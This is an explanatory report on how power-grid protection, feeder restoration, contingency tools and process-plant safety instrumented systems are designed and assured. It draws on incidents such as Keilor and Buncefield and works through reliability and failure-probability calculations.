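# Safety assurance for automated power grids, factories and cities when faults are resolved before people notice

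## What does it mean for a system to resolve a fault before anyone notices?

Power grids, industrial plants and city systems contain a lot of equipment that detects and handles faults automatically. A fault is an abnormal condition in equipment or software, such as a short circuit or a stuck valve, that may or may not cause a service failure. Much of this automation uses fixed logic, meaning rules that engineers wrote in advance, while some newer automation uses machine learning. The fastest systems finish responding before a person could react, and people learn what happened from alarms, logs or a site visit.

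At 14:52:57 on 29 June 2023, debris from a bird's nest short-circuited a 220-kilovolt transmission line near Keilor Terminal Station in Victoria, Australia. Protection relays, which measure current or voltage and open a circuit breaker when the values indicate a fault, tripped the line at both ends. They cleared the short circuit in 61.6 milliseconds. One breaker at each end then closed again automatically, the line went back into service, and no customer lost supply. Two control rooms watch over that line, one at its owner, AusNet, and one at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). According to AEMO's *Loss of SCADA and line protection at Keilor Terminal Station* (2024), both learned about 80 minutes later that the line had tripped and reclosed, after field staff had worked it out. (SCADA, supervisory control and data acquisition, is the system that carries measurements to a control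 room and commands back.)

People had noticed signs of trouble in the meantime, but nobody had yet connected them. Both control rooms received a low-voltage alarm from another station, and AusNet told AEMO to ignore it. Staff at a wind farm saw the lights dim. At 15:44 the owner of the undersea power cable to Tasmania asked AEMO whether there had been a large disturbance in Victoria.

### Stopping a fault, restoring supply, acting on a forecast

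Reactive action stops a fault that is already under way, as the Keilor relays did. Those relays acted at an ordinary speed. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) lists six faults on one American line within 82 seconds on 10 July 2024. Relays cleared each of them in 42 to 66 milliseconds, one in exactly 50. A bystander might see a flicker, but a control-room operator will often see less, because most SCADA systems collect each measurement only every two to six seconds, according to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). Even at two-second intervals, any one reading has only a 1-in-40 chance of being taken during a 50-millisecond fault. The operator has to infer the fault afterwards from breakers that have changed position and from recordings by relays and high-speed monitors.

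Restorative action brings supply back once the fault has stopped, either by re-energising the same line or by switching customers to another route. This can be slow enough for a person to do. AEMO's *Trip of the Farrell* describes an incident in Tasmania on 10 April 2020 that tripped two lines. One reclosed automatically within 11 seconds. The other had no automatic reclosing, and operators restored it by hand three minutes later. Automatic equipment and operators often share the work. After lightning struck in South Australia on 16 July 2021, two lines reclosed themselves in about a second, and operators closed the remaining breakers remotely 5 and 15 minutes after the strike, according to AEMO's *Trip of multiple Cherry Gardens 275 kV and 132 kV lines* (2021). Automatic restoration also makes a fault less visible in the control room, because a line that has reclosed looks much as it did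 before on the screen, instead of appearing as an outage.

Anticipatory action relies on a forecast and comes before any measurement crosses a limit. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, gives the fictional example of a machine-learning system that predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead. A person has a month to investigate the warning but can examine only the prediction and the sensor readings behind it, because the generator is still running. It is no easier to check the forecast afterwards. If a crew replaces the suspect part and nothing breaks, the forecast may have been right, or the crew may have thrown away a good part, which is the risk CISA names.

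Forecasts also drive much quicker decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes machine learning as a source of better forecasts and real-time recommendations for its operators. A wrong forecast can disturb a grid. On 19 August 2025, frequency on the Australian grid spiked after errors in self-forecasts, the predictions wind and solar farms submit of their own output. In *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch*, the trade site WattClarity attributed the spike to a vendor's glitch.

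### How much time a person has

The table puts these actions on one scale. The bands for frequency control come from NERC, and the relay, reclosing and switching times come from the incidents above. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 50 or 60. It falls when generation drops below demand and rises when generation exceeds demand.

| Time | Action | What carries it out | Can a person approve each action first? |
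|---|---|---|---|
| 40–70 milliseconds | Clearing a short circuit | Relay and breaker (fixed logic) | No |
| 0–12 seconds | Slowing a change in frequency | The inertia of spinning generators, which some newer equipment imitates | No |
| Half a second to about 80 seconds | Reclosing a line | Fixed logic | Hardly ever; a person can switch the function on or off beforehand |
| 10–60 seconds | Halting and steadying a frequency change | Governors, the speed controls on generators (fixed logic) | No |
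| 1–10 minutes | Returning frequency to its normal value | Central software and human dispatchers | Yes for the dispatchers' own steps, no for each automatic signal |
| 3–15 minutes | Closing breakers remotely | Operators | Yes |
| 10 minutes to hours | Bringing in and rebuilding reserves | Operators with software | Yes |
| Days to weeks | Maintenance after a prediction | Maintenance crews, sometimes on a model's advice | Yes |

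For the top row, the obstacle is human reaction time. Pressing a button in response to a flash of light takes about a quarter of a second, even with no decision to make, and that is four times as long as the whole clearance at Keilor. Australian rules require the main protection on a 220-kilovolt line to clear a fault within 120 milliseconds at the near end, so no staffing level or screen design would give a person time to approve the action.

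People still decide what the fast equipment will do, but they do so in advance, by choosing its settings and which functions to enable. These choices are standing rules that approve or forbid actions lasting seconds. Ten weeks after the Keilor incident, for example, AusNet turned off automatic reclosing on two of the lines there so that they could not reclose onto a fault while protection was missing.

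Further down the table, people have time to judge the particular case. After data centres suddenly dropped off its network on 22 July 2026, PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, brought its supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. Time alone is not enough, however. The operators responsible for Keilor had well over an hour to act, but for most of it they did not know that there was a decision to make.

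### Where the software sits

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. This includes a city's building controls and fire systems as well as substations and refineries. The Purdue model, a common way of describing operational technology, arranges the equipment in levels, and CISA and its partners use it to show where learned software fits.

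| Level | What is there | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors, breakers | Little of its own; supplies the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, protection relays | Fixed logic; some newer controllers also run small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Fixed alarms and displays; predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
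| 3: whole site | Production management, archives of past measurements | Predictive models for maintenance and for advice to operators |
| 4–5: enterprise | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, often working on data exported from the plant |

The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones, so the right-hand column is not a record of what is in use today, but it does show a broad pattern. Predictive machine learning, which estimates a quantity or a category from past data, appears at levels 0 to 3. Language models, which produce text, appear mostly at the business levels, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

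*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the relaying committee (PSRC) of the IEEE, the main electrical engineers' association, lists neural networks for high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults, such as a fallen wire on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect reliably. CISA's definition of AI is wide enough to also include ladder logic, the rule-by-rule programming that factories have used for decades, so a vendor could truthfully describe a plant as AI-controlled even if it had no learned components.

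### Failure, hazard, assurance and awareness

The loss of line protection at Keilor was more serious than the short circuit. At the moment of the short circuit, the 48-volt supplies to the station's communications equipment tripped, for a reason AusNet was still investigating ten months later. The main relays on the lines compared the current at the two ends of each line, which requires a data link. Without that link, five 220-kilovolt lines carried power for 105 minutes with no effective main or backup protection.

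A failure is the loss of a function that somebody relies on. Customers experienced no failure that afternoon, but the protection of five lines failed. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, in this case the possibility that a second short circuit would continue with nothing to clear it. No second fault occurred, but AEMO judged that one would very likely have pushed several pieces of equipment past their limits.

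Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing the right thing when it is needed. It does not cover, for example, whether a transmission tower can withstand a storm. Assurance means giving people justified confidence in such a system, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the Keilor relays would have needed evidence from test results, settings and past performance that they clear any short circuit on their line within the permitted time. It would also have had to list its conditions, including a working communications link. Each line had two sets of main relays in case one set failed, but both sets needed the link.

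Situation awareness is the human counterpart, and its three levels are perceiving the state of a system, understanding what that state means, and projecting what will come next. AusNet's control room received 1,038 notifications in five minutes, on a live list that showed 32 per screen. They included alarms that protection communication had failed on eight lines. The operators fell short mainly in understanding. They concluded that Keilor had a communications problem but did not realise that it extended to the protection. They also saw two open breakers at Altona, the far end of the faulted line. This matched a trip and reclosure exactly, but AusNet's operators did not make the connection, and AEMO's operators thought the readings were errors. AusNet's operators could not project what the next short circuit would do until 16:14, when their support staff established which lines had no protection.

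### Harmless, or only unseen

At 23:50 on 26 February 2020, lightning in Queensland caused simultaneous faults on two 275-kilovolt lines that share towers. Relays cleared both faults within 70 milliseconds, and both lines were fully back in service within six seconds. According to AEMO's *Trip of the Calvale to Stanwell 8873 and 8874 275 kV lines* (2020), no generation or load was lost, the grid stayed secure throughout, and the operator did not need to act. AEMO told the market 87 minutes after the event.

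That delay is slightly longer than the 82 minutes AEMO waited to hear about the missing protection at Keilor, so how long people take to find out is a poor guide to whether a silent fault matters. A better test is whether someone who had known at once would have acted differently. Knowing sooner would have changed nothing in Queensland, but it would have led to action at Keilor. AusNet has since written a plan for operators there to rearrange the network by remote switching within 30 minutes if the same loss happens again.

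Operators can lack information about a fault because the data never arrive, are buried among other alarms, or are not passed on promptly. AEMO lost its own SCADA system for around 55 minutes on 24 January 2021, across every region of its market (AEMO, 2021), and WattClarity relays AEMO's count of 18 incidents involving SCADA failure in just under three years. At Keilor, readings from the station itself stopped. The remaining data were buried among other alarms, but AusNet's later investigation found that they were enough to have identified the protection outage earlier. Transgrid, a neighbouring company, knew that its own line into Keilor had lost its main protection but did not promptly tell AEMO. Protection came back at 16:37, but AEMO had confirmation only at 17:04. In between, its staff considered reconfiguring the network to guard against a danger that had already passed.

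A fault that does no damage can still reveal a problem. When lightning struck two power lines in South Australia in July 2021, nobody lost supply and both lines recovered in a second. But a relay at Mount Barker also tripped one end of a third line, which had no fault, because the relay wrongly identified the direction of the fault current. Engineers traced the error to the relay's settings. AEMO then recommended that the line's owner correct the settings of other relays across its network, which could have made the same error during a more serious fault.

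## How do power grids clear faults and restore supply automatically?

The automation that clears faults on a power grid is nearly all fixed logic, while learned software mostly gives advice.

### From short circuit to open breaker

Many relays on transmission lines calculate impedance, in ohms, by dividing the voltage they measure by the current. A line's impedance grows with its length, so the result indicates how far away a short circuit is. On a 230-kilovolt line with an impedance of 20 ohms from end to end, the relay calculates about 265 ohms under an ordinary load of 500 amperes. If lightning causes a short circuit halfway along the line, the current jumps, the voltage drops sharply, and the relay calculates about 10 ohms.

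Engineers usually set such a relay to trip immediately for faults in about the first 80% of the line, which here means below 16 ohms. They don't set it to the full 20 ohms because measurement error could make a fault just beyond the far end look like one on the line itself. A second setting reaches past the far end but waits a few tenths of a second, so that a relay closer to the fault can act first. To trip the breaker, the relay energises its trip coil. The contacts part, and the arc between them goes out when the alternating current next passes through zero. If current is still flowing after roughly a fifth of a second, backup logic treats the breaker as stuck and opens the breakers around it, which ends the fault but disconnects more of the grid.

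On overhead lines, many faults disappear once the power is off. A reclosing relay waits for the hot, conductive air around the fault to disperse, then closes the breaker again. If the fault remains, the protection trips the breaker again, and after a set number of attempts the breaker stays open. The *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* from MRO, the reliability body for the central United States and parts of Canada, attributes 39% of the previous summer's momentary transmission outages (those shorter than a minute) to lightning.

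Reclosing does much less for storm damage because it cannot repair a fallen tower. Hurricane Helene caused 431 automatic transmission outages in September and October 2024, and 407 of them were sustained, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). Companies report momentary outages only at 200 kilovolts and above, so the true number of quick recoveries was probably higher.

Each attempt to reclose onto a lasting fault also sends fault current through the equipment again and causes another voltage dip. After about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid in Virginia during a line fault, NERC advised companies to consider such losses when they configure reclosing, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Utilities commonly switch reclosing off on underground cables, where faults rarely clear themselves,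 and on live lines while crews are working on them.

### Shedding load and acting on prearranged events

Relays and reclosing deal with a fault on one piece of equipment. Underfrequency load shedding deals with a shortage across the whole grid. When a large generator trips, the remaining machines supply the missing energy from their own rotation and slow down. The frequency at first falls at a rate of

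f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the kinetic energy in the spinning machines. A 60-hertz grid that stores 200 gigawatt-seconds and loses 2 gigawatts starts to fall at 0.3 hertz per second. Without any other response it would reach 59.5 hertz in under two seconds.

Governors and batteries normally stop the fall in frequency well before then. If they do not, relays at substations disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, for example 5% of demand at 59.5 hertz and another 5% at 59.3. Each relay measures frequency locally, so the scheme needs no communications or central computer. If a feeder has so much rooftop solar that it is sending power back to the grid, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

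NERC tracks the margin between the lowest frequency in a disturbance and the frequency at which load shedding begins. From 2020 to 2024 that margin grew in Texas and showed no clear trend in the large eastern and western grids. Texas RE credits fast-responding batteries for halting frequency drops earlier.

A remedial action scheme responds to a particular event that planners have studied in advance. Suppose two lines carry 1,500 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city, and either line alone can safely carry 1,000. Operators could limit the stations to 1,000 megawatts at all times, or they could install a scheme that disconnects 500 megawatts of generation within a fraction of a second of losing a line. The scheme lets the lines carry more on ordinary days, but the grid then depends on the scheme working correctly. It needs accurate information, usually from several sites, about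 which lines are in service and how much they carry, and it can do harm by acting when nothing has happened.

### Dependability against security

Protection engineers use "dependability" to mean a relay's ability to trip when needed, and "security" to mean its ability to avoid unnecessary trips. The relay at Mount Barker that tripped a healthy line in 2021 lacked security. Making a relay more sensitive, or letting it reach further along the line, generally improves dependability but reduces security.

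Adding relays does not remove the choice between missing faults and tripping wrongly, because somebody still has to decide how many relays must agree before they trip a line. Suppose the relays err independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a fault on its own line and a 1% chance of tripping for a fault elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Misses a real fault | Trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
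| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The arrangement in the last row costs more, and it avoids the trade-off only if the relays fail independently. If an engineer loads the same wrong setting into all three relays, they will all malfunction in the same way. At Keilor, duplicate relays shared a communications link and failed when the link failed.

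Transmission companies have mostly favoured dependability because an uncleared short circuit can destroy equipment and kill people, while planners design the grid to survive the unexpected loss of any one line. This argument is weaker when the grid has already lost several lines, because an unneeded trip may then start a cascade.

Recorded errors show the same tendency. North American regulators count a misoperation when a protection system fails to trip, trips late or trips when it should not, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. WECC, the reliability body for the western region, counted 53 misoperations there in the last quarter of 2025. Only six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, or about one for every 200 times protection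 operated.

NERC counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 protection operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 6.3% in 2023, but most of the improvement came from an 8% rise in operations, while misoperations fell by only 3%. Many misoperations are unrelated to faults, so a year with more lightning produces more correct trips and a lower rate even if the equipment is no better.

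NERC published its review of 2025 on 24 June 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Figures from two regions suggest that the progress of 2024 did not continue everywhere. MRO had 198 misoperations in 3,127 operations, or 6.3%, up from 6.1%. Texas RE reported a rise from 4.6% to 6.0%.

Most of the errors counted in the roughly 6% rate are extra trips, so the rate does not mean that protection fails in six faults out of a hundred. It also leaves out some defects, because the definition covers all the protection on a line together. If one of two relays is dead but the other clears the fault on time, that does not count as a misoperation. Misoperations often make a disturbance larger. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission events that met its threshold for analysis in 2024.

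### Restoring a feeder with four sections

Local distribution feeders usually run as branches from a single substation, so a fault near the start cuts off everyone beyond it. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software reconnects customers on parts of the line without a fault. Most versions follow fixed rules or search a model of the network for a permitted set of switching steps.

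For example, a feeder might serve 500 customers on each of four sections. From the substation, it runs through a breaker, section 1, switch A, section 2, switch B, section 3, switch C and section 4 to a tie switch. The tie switch is normally open and separates the feeder from a neighbouring one that can carry 10 megawatts and is carrying 6.5. A tree brings down a wire in section 2.

1. The substation relay opens the breaker. It recloses, finds the fault still there, and locks open. All 2,000 customers are now without power.
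2. The software reads the fault sensors. The breaker and switch A saw a surge of current, while switches B and C did not, so the fault lies between A and B.
3. The software opens A and B and waits for both to report that they are open.
4. It closes the breaker, which brings back section 1.
5. It checks the neighbouring feeder. Sections 3 and 4 were using 3.0 megawatts before the fault, and 3.5 are spare.
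6. It closes the tie switch, and the neighbouring feeder picks up sections 3 and 4 from the far end.

The whole sequence can take a minute or two. Section 2 stays dark until a crew repairs the wire.

Suppose switch B has a broken linkage. Its motor has turned and its indicator shows "open", but the contacts are still touching. When the tie switch closes, power flows backwards through sections 4 and 3 and into the wire on the ground. If the fault current is large, the neighbouring feeder's relay trips and its customers lose power too. A wire lying on dry soil may draw too little current for the relay to detect, so it stays live beside anyone who has walked up to it because the street is dark.

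A repair crew faces the same danger when a switch's position is recorded wrongly, for instance because a colleague operated it by hand without updating the control room's diagram. Because the diagram can be wrong, crews lock the switches open, put tags on them that block remote commands, test the wire for voltage and connect it to earth before they touch it. Crews are most exposed before they finish these steps, when they are still looking for the damage and the software may still be switching. Utilities can reduce the risk by disabling the automation when a crew arrives and by requiring a voltage or current reading to confirm each reported switch position.

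A wrong load estimate can overload the neighbouring feeder in step 5. The 3.0 megawatt estimate comes from meter readings taken while rooftop panels on sections 3 and 4 were producing another 1.0. Solar inverters shut down when the grid loses power and typically restart several minutes after it returns. The customers therefore need 4.0 megawatts from the grid at first, and the neighbouring feeder has to carry 10.5. After a long outage in hot weather, demand is even higher because the air conditioners all start at once. The overloaded wires heat up and sag towards whatever is underneath, or a relay trips the feeder and the outage grows from 500 customers to several thousand. A cautious design would use the highest plausible demand for the check and restore only section 4 if the feeder could not carry both sections.

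### What the outage index leaves out

Utilities usually summarise their reliability with SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, which is the total minutes without power across all customers divided by the number of customers served. The companion index, SAIFI, is the average number of interruptions per customer. Both cover only "sustained" interruptions.

IEEE (2004) gives the example of a utility with 2,000 customers and three interruptions in a day: 200 customers for 20 minutes, 400 for one minute and 700 for 513.5 minutes. The resulting average of 181.73 minutes per customer excludes the one-minute interruption. The 2012 edition of the standard sets the threshold for exclusion at five minutes, according to Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)*, which adds that many countries consider this too long. T&D World's *Understanding Distribution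 Reliability Metrics* gives the same threshold. The current edition is IEEE's *Guide for Electric Power Distribution Reliability Indices* (2022).

In that example, counting the missing interruption would have added only 0.2 minutes to the duration index. The omission matters more when automation shortens customers' interruptions enough that they are no longer counted. Suppose the repair on the four-section feeder takes two hours, and a crew without automation needs an hour to reconnect the healthy sections by hand.

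| | Customers who lost power | SAIDI for the feeder | SAIFI for the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by hand, 60 minutes | 2,000 | 75 minutes | 1.00 |
| Automatic, 6 minutes | 2,000 | 34.5 minutes | 1.00 |
| Automatic, 4 minutes | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 0.25 |

Every row describes the same fault, in which a tree brought down a wire. Most of the improvement in SAIDI is real, because 1,500 customers got their power back almost an hour sooner. SAIFI falls from 1.00 to 0.25 because switching two minutes faster removes those customers from the count. A utility could therefore report fewer interruptions every year while its trees, wires and insulators failed as often as before. The IEEE standard has a separate index for momentary interruptions, and a count of faults per kilometre of line would show the condition of the equipment more directly.

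### Tools that look ahead

Contingency analysis is the established way to anticipate trouble on a transmission grid. Software first estimates the present state of the network from SCADA measurements. It then removes each line, transformer or generator from a model in turn and calculates where the power would go. If two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60, neither is overloaded, but losing one would put about 120 on the other. The software lists that as a violation, and operators can reduce the flow before a line fails. The analysis runs every few minutes and uses physical equations rather than machine learning.

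The analysis is reliable only if its model of the network is accurate. NERC recorded ten significant losses of state estimation or contingency analysis in 2024, up from six the year before, mostly because of errors in how companies modelled their neighbours' networks. An ordinary contingency study also assumes that protection will clear the fault, so it would not have revealed the danger at Keilor.

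Choosing how to correct a violation is harder than finding it. Operators can change generation, which costs money, or reroute power by switching lines and changing connections inside substations, which costs little but offers tens of thousands of options even on a modest grid. RTE, the French transmission operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether learned controllers could make that choice. Entrants train an agent in a simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives data on the power flows and may switch equipment or adjust generation. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and the run ends if part of the grid loses power. The score depends on how long the agent keeps the grid running and at what cost.

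In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and a separate track in which the share of renewable energy varied. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. The leading entries cut the huge list of possible actions to a much smaller one, trained a neural network to rank what remained, and tried the best candidates in the simulator before acting. Many acted only when a line was close to its limit. Even the winners failed to keep the grid running in some test scenarios. In 2021 the organisers rewarded agents for warning a human operator in time before a failure, and the 2022 edition moved to a 118-substation grid with storage and far more wind and solar power. More recent work, such as the RL2Grid benchmark and the European project AI4REALNET, builds on the same simulator.

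These results show that learning combined with search can find useful switching actions much faster than a person could. They are weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a real grid, because the simulated measurements are cleaner, the simulator that checks an action closely resembles the one that scores it, and a failed run does no damage.

RTE is also experimenting with language models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that gives a model 34 tools for working with the company's own grid simulator. An engineer might ask what happens if a certain line is disconnected. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, the engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. The software can also export the study as an ordinary program so that somebody can check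 or repeat it.

In early tests on standard networks and full-size French ones, the system completed a multi-step contingency study, but Picault and Goubet leave quantitative benchmarking to future work, so there is no error rate yet. A study can produce more results than the model can process, so the software first filters out limit violations that it classes as unimportant. The details remain available on request, but an engineer who reads only the summary may not know that anything was left out.

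| Tool | How it decides | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relays, reclosing, underfrequency load shedding, remedial action schemes | Fixed logic | Act without approval |
| FLISR | Fixed rules or a search of a network model | Acts at some utilities, proposes steps to an operator at others |
| Contingency analysis | Physical simulation | Advises |
| ERCOT's machine-learning forecasts and recommendations | Learned | Advise |
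| Competition agents | Learned, combined with search | Act only in simulators |
| RTE's language-model agents | Language model calling a simulator | Run test studies under human validation; not in operational use |

### How engineers assure the automation that acts

On the North American bulk grid, most of the formal assurance comes from NERC's mandatory standards. They begin with coordination studies, in which engineers simulate faults at many points and check that the nearest relay acts first and that its backup waits long enough. Owners must review relay settings at least every six years, either with a new study or by checking whether fault currents have changed by 15% or more. The interval matters more as spinning generators are replaced by wind, solar and batteries, because the inverters they use supply much less current to a short circuit, and a setting that was once correct can become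 wrong.

The standard PRC-005-6 requires owners to test an ordinary relay at least every six years, or at least every twelve if the relay monitors itself and raises an alarm when it finds a problem. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Hargrave, 2026) reported no progress in February 2026 on a project to modify the standard. A maintenance test can show that a relay operates according to its settings, but not that the settings are right. Incorrect settings caused 26% of North American misoperations in 2024, according to NERC, and 41% of those in the western region, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025). Another 9% of the continental total came from "as-left" errors, in which workers left equipment in the wrong condition after finishing a job, so testing itself adds some risk.

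Remedial action schemes get closer attention because each one is custom-built. The regional reliability coordinator reviews a scheme before it enters service. Planners check at least every five years whether the grid still needs it and whether it could interfere with other schemes. Its owner must also test it periodically and analyse each time it operated or should have operated.

Owners of ordinary protection systems have 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether it tripped correctly. If it did not, they must look for the cause and plan a correction, or explain why none is possible. They also report every operation and misoperation to a shared database. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* (Bernhagen) describes how MRO follows up with the companies that account for about 80% of its region's misoperations. NERC (2026) planned to publish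 its first annual analysis of misoperations for protection engineers by the end of the year, focusing on how individual events unfolded rather than on rates.

This routine works because a relay with known settings responds the same way to the same measurements, so an engineer can replay an event and find the line of logic or the number that was wrong. Engineers can also learn from thousands of real operations a year. The learned controllers from the competitions do not yet have either advantage.

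NERC's standards cover only the bulk grid, however, so they do not apply to the four-section feeder. Local utilities decide how to test FLISR software and confirm switch positions, within general electrical safety rules. State regulators track the results largely through SAIDI and SAIFI. Neither index would reflect a tie switch closing onto a fallen wire unless the mistake also left customers without power for more than five minutes.

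## How do factories and process plants assure automatic shutdown and control?

Protection relays on power grids operate thousands of times a year across a continent, so engineers can count how often they go wrong. But the emergency shutdown system on a chemical plant may sit idle for ten years, and its owner has to use tests and the failure records of similar equipment to estimate how likely it is to work. Almost all emergency shutdown systems run on fixed logic. A few plants use learned controllers to adjust valves during normal production, but they leave emergency shutdown to the fixed-logic systems.

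### Layers of protection

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. If steam keeps heating the column after its cooling has failed, the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. A plant might have four defences against this:

1. The basic control system measures the pressure and adjusts a steam valve continuously to hold it at 6 bar.
2. At 8 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has perhaps ten minutes to cut the steam.
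3. At 10 bar the safety instrumented system closes a second steam valve. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it does nothing except bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.
4. At 12 bar a relief valve opens and vents vapour to a flare. A spring holds it shut and the pressure pushes it open, so it needs no power or software.

Engineers usually choose a shut-off valve that needs air pressure or current to stay open, so that a cut cable closes it.

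Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often every layer of protection will fail and cause an accident. Suppose the basic control fails dangerously once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the safety system fails one time in 200, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year, or one in two million years. The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

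The layers would not be independent if the first three shared a pressure sensor. Suppose that sensor sticks at 6 bar once in 50 years. The controller would leave the steam on, no alarm would sound, and the safety system would not act. Only the relief valve would remain to protect the column, which would burst about once in 5,000 years, 400 times as often as with independent layers.

Plants keep the safety system, including its sensors and valves, separate from the controller it guards, and they prevent the controller from changing the safety system's settings. Engineers can then replace a controller without having to assure the shutdown function again. Analysts rarely assume that an operator responding to an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, and even a tenfold reduction is optimistic during an alarm flood, when hundreds of alarms arrive together.

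On 11 December 2005, a tank gauge stuck at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London while a pipeline was filling the tank with petrol. The operators' alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. The switch was correctly independent of the gauge, but it had a hidden failure, a defect that has no effect until the part is needed.

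### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and manufacturers of sensors and logic units design to it. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. The level depends on the average probability of failure when needed for functions that a plant needs less than about once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures for functions that work often or continuously.

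| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. A vendor's "SIL 3 transmitter" is one that engineers may use in a SIL 3 function, but a poor valve can still reduce that function to SIL 1.

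Engineers work backwards from the risk the company will accept. On the column, the other three layers leave one rupture in 10,000 years. If the company will accept one in two million years, the safety system may fail at most one time in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. Process plants seldom specify SIL 4, and engineers who find they need it usually redesign the process instead.

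To qualify for a level, a system must meet the numerical target, and its engineers must follow the standards' rules for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the software. These rules get stricter as the level rises.

### The probability of failure on demand

The failures that matter most here are dangerous and undetected. A shut-off valve that has rusted open, for example, looks normal until somebody tries to close it. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds and repairs them all, the probability that the channel has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. The average is half of that:

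probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in 114 years of service) and a test every 8,760 hours give a result of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is just inside the column's target.

Now suppose the plant installs two complete channels, either of which can shut off the steam. If they failed independently, the answer would be (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. (The divisor is 3 and not 4 because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before a test.) But some causes disable both channels together. A technician may miscalibrate both sensors on the same morning, or the same sticky residue may block both pressure lines. If a share β of failures has a common cause, the formula becomes

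((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

With β at 5%, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second, for common causes, is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Common causes therefore account for nine-tenths of the total, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The second channel cuts the probability by a factor of 18, but a third channel would only bring it down to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Making the two channels different, with sensors from different makers or based on different measuring principles, would help more. If that reduced β to 2%, the total would fall by more than half, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

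The 5% is the weak point in this calculation. Engineers usually estimate it by scoring a checklist of factors such as physical separation and maintenance practice, because few plants have enough double failures to measure it directly. The result of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ is therefore less precise than it looks.

### Tests, diagnostics and voting

A proof test exercises the safety function to find failures that normal operation does not reveal. The best test raises the actual pressure, or closely simulates it, and checks that the valve closes fully. Because a full test stops production, plants often run a partial one. They may inject a false signal at the sensor and move the valve only part of the way, which would not reveal a valve that leaks when shut.

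If the yearly test finds only 90% of hidden failures and the other 10% remain until an overhaul every ten years, the single channel's probability of failure rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 8.3 × 10⁻³. The channel still meets SIL 2 but misses the column's target by a wide margin. Testing can also introduce faults, as it can on the grid.

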